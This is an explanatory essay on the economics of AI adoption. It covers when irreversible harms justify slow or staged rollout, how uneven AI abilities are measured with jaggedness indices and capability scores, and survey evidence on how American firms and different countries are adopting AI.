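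The recommended pace of adoption is very slow. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the safest industries should start after about 18 years at 2.6% growth and after about 9 at 3.8%. When the new technology grows faster, the first industries should therefore adopt it sooner and the last ones later.

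Faster growth holds back adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. The increase is sevenfold because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the two values would be about 42 and 83, only a twofold increase. The case for gradual adoption is much more robust than the figure of 60 years.

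Unregulated companies would adopt the technology faster, because they bear only part of the damage. If a company in the two-period example bore 15 of the 60 in damage, irreversible adoption would be worth 15 to it and waiting would be worth 8. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology can correct this, but a single rate for every industry may not be enough. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax would delay everyone and still leave such companies among the first to adopt. A government could instead bar the most dangerous industries from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

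All this assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which wider use raises the chance of discovering harm. If people learn by doing and can reverse adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt sooner.

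When adoption can't be reversed, a regulator who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm should still limit it a little, in case the first users reveal a problem. A regulator who expects the opposite may need to allow some use, because otherwise nobody will find out whether the fear was justified.

In the two-period example, the dispute is over whether waiting is worth 8 or 0. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they accept that people may learn more from early adoption. The two sides are probably right about different harms. Scientific American reports that in 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. The company could discover this without millions of users. But a laboratory test can hardly show what happens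 to pupils' motivation once schools, examiners and employers have all adapted to AI. Gans gives education as an example of this problem.

Laboratory results can also create false confidence. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. MacKenzie reports that designers came to trust their computer calculations more during this time, especially as some senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how much ageing affected the weapons.

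Small trials look like a good compromise, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends them instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that regulators choose between immediate release and a controlled experiment, and use any experiment's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

A trial is worth less if it can miss the harm. The value of 7.8 in the table assumes that a trial at a tenth of the scale always detects the harm. In Gans's model, such a trial would detect it only a tenth of the time. People would then be too unsure to expand, and the trial would be worth only 0.6. To beat immediate adoption at full scale, the trial would have to detect the harm at least five times in six. A small trial might do this for bad medical advice, which can hurt the first patients who receive it. It would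 be much less likely to detect harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses the same system.

The same question arises for the pauses AI developers proposed in 2026. In June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic asked the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause their most advanced research. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

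### Keeping an alternative available

Discovering a harm helps only if people can do something about it. Gans suggests preparing in advance, for example by strengthening computer security and support for people who lose their jobs. In the two-period example, if such measures halved the possible loss to 30, irreversible adoption would be worth 12, and there would be no reason to wait.

Gans also recommends public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, so that an alternative is ready if the leading design proves harmful. Gans notes that regulation of leaded petrol and CFCs pushed people to adopt substitutes and encouraged research that made those substitutes more practical.

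But in Gans's later model of competing technologies, it is sometimes better to keep improving a harmful design than to back the alternative. Suppose that each advance in a design adds 10 to its benefit, and that harm subtracts 15. Design A has advanced once and has proved harmful, so its net benefit is −5. Design B has not advanced, and nobody knows whether it is harmful. Another advance in A would raise its net benefit to 5. A first advance in B would give it a net benefit of 10 if it is harmless and −5 if it is harmful. If the chance that B is harmful is above one in three, researchers should put most of their effort into A.

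Improving the leading design works here only because the harm stays the same size while the benefit grows. If harm grew in proportion to benefit, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, another advance would take A from a loss of 5 to a loss of 10. For AI, harm seems more likely to grow this way when the danger is deliberate misuse, since a model that writes better code can probably also write better code for criminals. Improving the leading design makes more sense when the harm is a fixed nuisance, or when the research goes directly into making it safer.

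Gans finds that making companies pay for the damage they cause often works better than banning a technology or research on it. A company that expects to pay has a reason to consider harms that nobody has yet confirmed, and it can keep using the technology where the benefits are large enough. In the two-period example, a company that had to pay the full 60 would wait, which is also what society would want. But a company with only 15 in assets could pay no more than that, so it would still adopt at once.

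## Uneven ability across tasks

AI models often perform unevenly on tasks of similar difficulty. Trying a model on a few tasks is therefore a less reliable guide to how well it will do others than it would be with a person, which makes it harder to decide when to adopt AI.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could outperform people at some tasks but struggled with others that seemed basic. As Morris and colleagues recount, high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation compared with perception. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, offered a rule of thumb that computers would be better at reasoning than at seeing. Language models made it harder to predict which tasks computers would do well. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) did well on complex language tasks but could not reliably do simple arithmetic, which pocket calculators had done for decades.

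### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) gave this unevenness its current name. The frontier separates tasks that AI can do well from those it can't, and two tasks that look equally difficult to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it. People using AI do better work on tasks inside the frontier and worse work on tasks outside it.

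The researchers tested this on 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group. The consultants first did a task unaided, then were randomly assigned to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing instructions for it. About half did 18 tasks for launching a new product, such as thinking up ideas and writing persuasive text. The rest had to solve a business case by combining spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes.

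| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: minutes taken | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 helped with the product tasks. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31%, and those in the top half improved by 11%.

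In the business case, GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Graders still found their answers more coherent, so a manager judging the work by how well it read could easily have preferred the wrong recommendation. The guide seems to have made things worse, but a gap of 11 percentage points between two groups of about 120 people could be chance.

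The experiment shows that such tasks exist but not that they are common, because the researchers used a single business case, chosen to lie outside the frontier. Vaccaro and colleagues provide broader evidence in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites it to argue that a person working with AI often does worse than the better of the two would alone. But most of the 106 experiments used much simpler systems than today's language models, so they do not replicate the consultants' result.

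GPT-4 was the best available model in June 2023, but its failure does not show which business cases current models get wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting every such failure on each new model.

### A number for jaggedness

Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured people working with AI, so their results depend partly on how carefully people check its answers. The index that Morris and colleagues propose measures the model alone. For each task i, it expresses the model's score x_i in human standard deviations:

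z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here μ_i is the average human score and σ_i is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. Any z beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 in either direction, counts as the limit, so that one extreme task cannot dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z values across all N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

where z̄ is their average. Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1:

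| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. Google's later model is smoother by this measure because it improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

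Part of this fall was almost inevitable. Full marks in mathematics are only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. Because of these ceilings, even a model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47 and so would not count as smooth.

The human baseline also affects the result. The mathematics baseline comes from students who qualified for a selective competition, while the puzzle baseline represents people in general. Suppose ordinary adults would solve one of the 15 mathematics problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both models would then reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26.

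The choice of tasks also affects the index. If we replaced the mathematics test with four similar ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would drop from 1.50 to 1.20 without any change in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest starting from a list of mental abilities, practical skills or actual uses of AI. But a list of mental abilities may have ten or twenty entries, while one European list of job skills has about 14,000. How finely a list divides mathematics determines how much mathematics counts in the index.

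### One ability or many

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which seems to contradict jaggedness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

Most models have taken only some of these tests. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

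score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable scores 73%, and one 20 points more capable scores 88%. A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it excels in its field.

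A single number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what that number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were strong at agentic tasks, which involve working through many steps with tools, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

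AI models can be jagged even if a strong general factor explains their scores, because the factor describes how models differ from one another and jaggedness describes how they compare with people. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in mathematics and 20%, 30% and 40% on visual puzzles. One factor explains all the differences between them. But if people average 50% in mathematics and 90% on the puzzles, all three models are jagged, since they are better than people at mathematics and worse at the puzzles.

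Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Progress in a contingent world could still be broad, but only for as long as developers could afford to keep funding all of those abilities.

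Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Later models also tend to have more computation and better data behind them, which would produce a general factor even if their abilities had nothing else in common. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. (Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so this is not evidence that Claude is weak at mathematics now.)

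Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, also found that developers' priorities matter. Across 34 models from ten developers, scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark correlated at 0.72, so either one accounts for about half the variance in the other. But an extra point on one test was associated with 1.15 more points on the other among Google's models, and only 0.23 among those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models also shifted from relatively strong in science to relatively strong in coding. These differences are hard to explain if developers can raise only one underlying ability. However, the slopes for individual developers are very uncertain, because each is based on only three or four models on average.

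Krakauer (2026) suggests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering.

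The second figure shows very little, because the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if four models had unrelated scores on four tests. So few points always line up to some extent. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change. Benchmarks also stop separating the best models once those models all approach full marks, and the small remaining differences may be mostly noise.

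A better test would use a benchmark of an unusual task that was absent from every model's training data. If scores on it still rose with the ECI, that would be evidence for the deep world. However, Epoch AI points out that outsiders do not know what the training data contain, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### Why abilities are uneven

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) attributes jaggedness to training that puts more pressure on some abilities than on others. It proves that when training is concentrated in this way, the gains across abilities must differ by at least a certain amount. It also analyses how connections between abilities affect how hard it is to balance them.

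Those connections affect how unevenly abilities improve. Suppose a developer spends 80 units of training on coding and 20 on writing, and a fraction s of each carries over to the other. Coding then gains 80 + 20s and writing gains 20 + 80s, a difference of 60 × (1 − s). The difference is 60 in a purely contingent world, where s is 0, and 30 if half the training carries over. In a purely deep world, where s is 1, both abilities improve equally however the developer divides the training.

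Developers have a practical reason to concentrate on abilities such as mathematics and programming. A computer can automatically check whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, but not whether a marketing plan is good. A model can therefore make millions of attempts at mathematical and programming problems and learn from the successes. Morris and colleagues suggest that this method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, may increase jaggedness.

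The record of AI overtaking experts seems to fit this pattern. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the experts within roughly a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, with experts translating the problems for them. In 2025, its systems scored 35, working from the ordinary text within the time limit.

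The record of AI progress is biased toward tasks with checkable answers, because these are the easiest to turn into benchmarks. If AI had improved just as fast at writing marketing plans, fewer people would have measured it. OpenAI's GDPval test avoids part of this problem by having professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with that of human experts without being told which is which. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the expert on just under half the tasks, roughly three times as often as models a year earlier, so progress was evidently fast outside mathematics and coding too.

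Training a model on a checkable task does not guarantee that it will improve, even on that task. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained small models on one mathematics problem at a time. One model solved its problem in 10 of 16 attempts before training and in none of 16 later. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, but it shows that the amount of training on a task does not reliably predict how much a model will improve.

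Gaps in training data may also explain some weak points. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that people publish the results of their thinking far more often than the process, such as noticing that an approach is failing and trying another. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often set up illegal positions. Claude had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. Mineault and colleagues expected later models to avoid this particular error.

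Scarce data probably harm a model more than a person. According to Margondai and colleagues, a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times as many. A model that needs so many examples may learn little from a few. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has yet collected large datasets of human thought processes and used them to test whether the weak points disappear.

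Even a network with plenty of data can learn a subject unevenly. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial game whose intermediate steps are known exactly. In each round, the network receives a board with four weights placed in five slots and must predict the category of the next board. The answer depends only on the total weight in slot 1 in the current and earlier rounds.

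After training, a simple classifier could read slot 1's total from the network's internal state for 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37%. For the other slots, which do not affect the prediction, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The networks thus developed the intermediate knowledge their task required.

Their average error was tiny, but on some constructed sequences their predictions were as wrong as if they had been based on an incorrect record of the earlier rounds. Networks also misjudged boards where slot 1's total was close to the boundary between two categories. They misjudged at most two of 24,435 boards when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when the same totals were supplied as ordinary numbers.

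Missing or poorly delivered intermediate knowledge therefore caused part of the unevenness. The networks had the same training data, so these differences cannot come from gaps in coverage, on which Gans bases a model of AI's unreliability. But some networks failed certain sequences even with exact totals. Tsiokos also trained only three networks for each condition, each with only about 40,000 weights, so the same may not be true of language models.

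### Whether profiles are becoming smoother

The best evidence comes from giving the same tests to successive models. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, began with an intelligence test for humans. Most of the models they tried, all from 2023 and 2024, scored around the 99th percentile or higher in verbal comprehension and working memory but below the 1st percentile in visual reasoning. The researchers then wrote harder tests and gave them to six Gemini models, including these three:

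| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in words | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Algebra in pictures | 28% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 36% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55% | 63% | 80% |

The two algebra tests use the same kind of equations, one in words and the other as pictures of balanced scales. The gap between scores on the two was 33 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

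In their abstract, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call visual-perceptual organisation "largely stagnant", which describes the earlier models better than the latest. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the missing part in 39 of 49 pictures, compared with 27 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the algebra gap had to shrink once both scores approached 100%. The new tests also have no human baseline, so they cannot show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro sees as well as people do.

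Other well-known weaknesses have faded. GAIA is a set of questions meant to be simple for people. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but later systems did far better. Leading models scored under 5% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. By the summer of 2026, the best models had probably overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles, though not the best human solvers. The gap may persist longer in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, but robots are improving too, and that figure may already be out of date.

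As tasks get longer, people's success rate declines much more slowly than AI models' does, and this difference has hardly changed since 2023. Mineault and colleagues measure the decline by dividing a model's time horizon at 80% success by its usual horizon at 50%, so a lower ratio means a slower decline. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% horizon rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed at about 0.2, compared with 0.04 for people.

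On a task ten times as long as one completed half the time, a model with a ratio of 0.2 would succeed about 3% of the time and a person about 21%. These figures assume that success follows a Weibull curve, a standard formula for how long things last before they fail. Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to people's ability to notice and correct their own mistakes. Another possible reason is that the human figure pools many people. If some are much more skilled than others, the skilled ones keep succeeding at lengths where the rest have failed, which flattens the combined curve even if nobody recovers from mistakes.

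The same improvement can also make a model look smoother or more jagged, depending on whether the index limits very high scores. Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1 below it on visual puzzles, and its successor is 10 above in mathematics and 0.5 above on the puzzles. With Morris and colleagues' limit of 3, the index falls from 2 to 1.25. Without the limit, it rises from 2 to 4.75. The limited version is more useful to someone worried about hidden weak spots, while the unlimited one better reflects how far the model exceeds people in its best subject.

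## From uneven ability to uneven adoption

A person may be right to refuse to use an AI model that does most tasks well if its weak spots are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out when this is the case.

### A bridge with hidden gaps

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. It is reliable near a known point and worst in the middle of a long gap, and users cannot see where the known points are. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index compares a model with people, whereas unevenness in Gans's model means that some gaps are longer than others.

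The line is like a bridge whose supports are the known points. Suppose the spans between supports alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average length of the span under their feet is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark with one question from each span would weight short and long spans equally, so it would make the AI look more reliable than users find it.

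If the developer adds a support in the middle of every span, the spans become 1 and 4 metres long and the walker's average falls to 3.4 metres. The bridge is much safer, but it is just as uneven because the walker still spends 80% of the distance on spans four times as long as the others.

### When to refuse the tool

Gans assumes that correct answers vary along the line like a random walk. The AI's expected squared error at a distance d from one end of a gap of length X is then

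e = d · (X − d) / X

The error e is zero at both ends of the gap, X/4 in the middle, and X/6 on average. Using the AI for a task is worth 1 − e/q, where q is the error a user can tolerate, and doing without it is worth 0. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, and low when a mistake could kill a patient.

A user who cannot see the gaps has to use the AI for everything or for nothing. The average error on the original bridge is 6.8/6, or about 1.13, so anyone with a q below that should not use the AI. A user who relied on the average span of 5 metres would expect an error of only 0.83 and might use it by mistake.

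For a user with a q of 1, the average value per task is:

| | Original bridge | Twice as many supports |
|---|---|---|
| Using the AI for everything | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Refusing it | 0 | 0 |
| Seeing the gaps and using the AI only where it helps | 0.24 | 0.43 |

On the original bridge, a user who can see the gaps relies on the AI only on the short spans and within about 1.2 metres of each end of the long ones. That covers 43% of tasks and makes the AI worth using, which it would not be if the user couldn't see the gaps. With twice as many supports, the error never exceeds 1, so the user can rely on the AI everywhere and no longer benefits from seeing the gaps. Reliable warnings about doubtful answers are therefore most valuable when a model is not yet good enough to use without them.

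Developers can also help by spacing the supports more evenly. In general, the average gap that users experience is

average gap × (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. On the original bridge CV is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If supports are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users experience gaps twice as long as the average. If every span were 5 metres, CV would be 0 and the average error 0.83, so our user could accept the AI without seeing the gaps.

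Ability remains uneven with growth in this model because Gans assumes that new supports land at random. In practice, developers look for failures and try to fix them, which may be why Gemini caught up on algebra in pictures. Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about common subjects that the training data cover well, they encounter fewer long gaps than the model predicts.

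If all users had the same tolerance q, adoption would jump from nobody to everybody once the average error fell below q. Since tolerances differ, users would adopt AI gradually as it steadily improved, and adoption could follow an S-curve if most tolerances were close to the average.

### One weak step

Many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose there are ten, and an AI succeeds 99.9% of the time at nine of them and 50% of the time at the other. If failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

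0.999⁹ × 0.5 = 49.6%

Raising the weak step to 95% lifts the total to 94%. Perfecting the other nine would lift it only to 50%.

Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, calls such weak steps bottlenecks. One of Mollick's examples is a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the medical research on a question. The model took two days to do what would traditionally have been about 12 years of work. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. Other bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's abilities. However quickly AI finds promising drugs, clinical trials still have to recruit and monitor patients.

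A slow step limits speed in a similar way. If a job has ten one-hour steps and AI does nine of them instantly, the job still takes an hour, so AI can make it at most ten times faster. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing too little of another. Growth then depends heavily on the tasks people still do, even when machines improve rapidly at the rest.

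But people can sometimes reorganise work around a weak step. If failures at the 50% step are easy to spot and each attempt is independent, allowing five attempts raises that step's chance of success to 97%, and the whole job's to 96%, without a better model. This works for code with a good set of tests, but not for a business case in which the wrong answer looks convincing.

Another way is to give the weak step to a person who now has more time for it. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model this in *O-Ring Automation*. Suppose a job has three steps, and the quality of the result is the product of the three steps' qualities. A worker's quality on a step equals the share of the day spent on it, while a machine's quality is 0.5 on every step.

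| Steps automated | Quality of the result |
|---|---|
| None | ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.04 |
| One | 0.5 × ½ × ½ = 0.125 |
| Two | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Three | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |

Automating two steps of a three-step job makes the worker more valuable, because they can give the remaining step their full attention. Automating that step is then worthwhile only if the machine can match a worker who does nothing else.

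Companies seem to need this kind of reorganisation. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study based on 66 interviews at 58 of its business customers. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. Faster coding also moved the bottleneck to reviewing the extra code. One company tried to double its expert reviewers' output by automating approval, but the reviewers resisted.

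Anthropic has met the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they spend time building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic has an interest in presenting AI as productive, but this finding is about a limit on AI's usefulness.

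### Why the benefits may come late

Electricity took decades to transform factories, largely because owners had to rebuild them, as Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920.

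At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But a factory with years of use left was expensive to abandon, so many owners waited until theirs wore out.

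Measured productivity can even fall during such a change. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and then five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 95, so productivity appears to drop by 5%, because the accounts do not count the new design as output. If output then rises to 110, productivity appears to jump by 16%, although part of that jump is the return on the redesign.

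Surveys of executives fit the early part of a J-curve. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. These answers would also fit a technology whose benefits never arrive. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether firms that reorganised early became more productive than similar firms that did not.

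### American firms and the S-curve

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the national results. Averaging three surveys at a time removes some of the noise:

| Middle of the three surveys | Share of firms using AI | Increase over the previous 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 17.4% | |
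| 8 March 2026 | 18.7% | 7% |
| 14 June 2026 | 21.0% | 12% |
| 20 September 2026 | 24.1% | 15% |

No single logistic curve fits these figures, whatever its ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage increase shrinks as the level rises, but here the percentage increase doubled. The figures cover a short period, however, and some firms may have become users only because a supplier added AI to software they already had.

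Small firms may explain the acceleration. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May, when less than 20% of the smallest firms used AI. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used it by early October. Most firms are small, so national adoption accelerates when they begin to use AI. Each size group could be following its own S-curve even though the total does not.

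Large firms still lead in AI use. In October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. In May, the rate of AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14% in retail.

AI use among large firms rose in 2026 after appearing to fall in 2025. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo showed the share of large firms using AI slipping from about 14% to 12%. Among firms of the same size, use then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to over 40% in October.

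Those two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because in November 2025 the Bureau went from asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" to asking about its use in any business function. Combining the two series would show a large jump that came mostly from the new wording. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The national figure went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

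Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected AI use to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

### Trying AI and relying on it

Estimates of AI use among businesses range from under a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, mainly because surveys ask different people different questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, some of them probably without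 their employer's knowledge. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* separates trying AI from using it regularly. Of the small and medium-sized businesses it surveyed, 88% had tried AI, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it often. About 14% had therefore tried it but now used it rarely or never. Some of these firms may have abandoned AI, and others may never have got beyond a first experiment.

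Fewer still have built their work around AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The share using AI therefore has little room left to grow in this group, while deep integration is still at an early stage. These owners are probably keener on AI than most, since they chose to join a business programme.

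None of these surveys measures abandonment properly. If 20% of firms use AI, and in the next three months 2% of all firms stop and 4% start, the total rises to 22%, which hides the firms that stopped. The Census Bureau could count those firms, because it returns to the same businesses every 12 weeks.

People are also using AI for a wider range of tasks. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Newer uses include questions about sport and home repairs, which have little to do with work.

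### Gaps between countries

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from usage data on its own systems and adjusts for each country's devices and internet access. The first three columns below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last from The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026):

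| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries ("Global North") | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Developing countries ("Global South") | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. If developing countries were on the same S-curve as richer ones but had started later, the gap in points would widen for years and then close, but it would remain if their adoption levelled off at a lower rate.

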